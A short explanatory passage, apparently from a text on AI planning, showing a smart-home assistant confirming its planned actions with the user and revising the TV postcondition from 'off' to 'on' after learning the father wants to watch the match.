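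The assistant can get that information by asking before it acts. It could say, "I'll dim the lights, turn the heating up to 21, put on jazz and turn off the TV. Is there anything else?" If the user answers that their father wants to watch the match, the postcondition for the TV changes from "off" to "on". The TV is already on, so the assistant only has to leave it alone.
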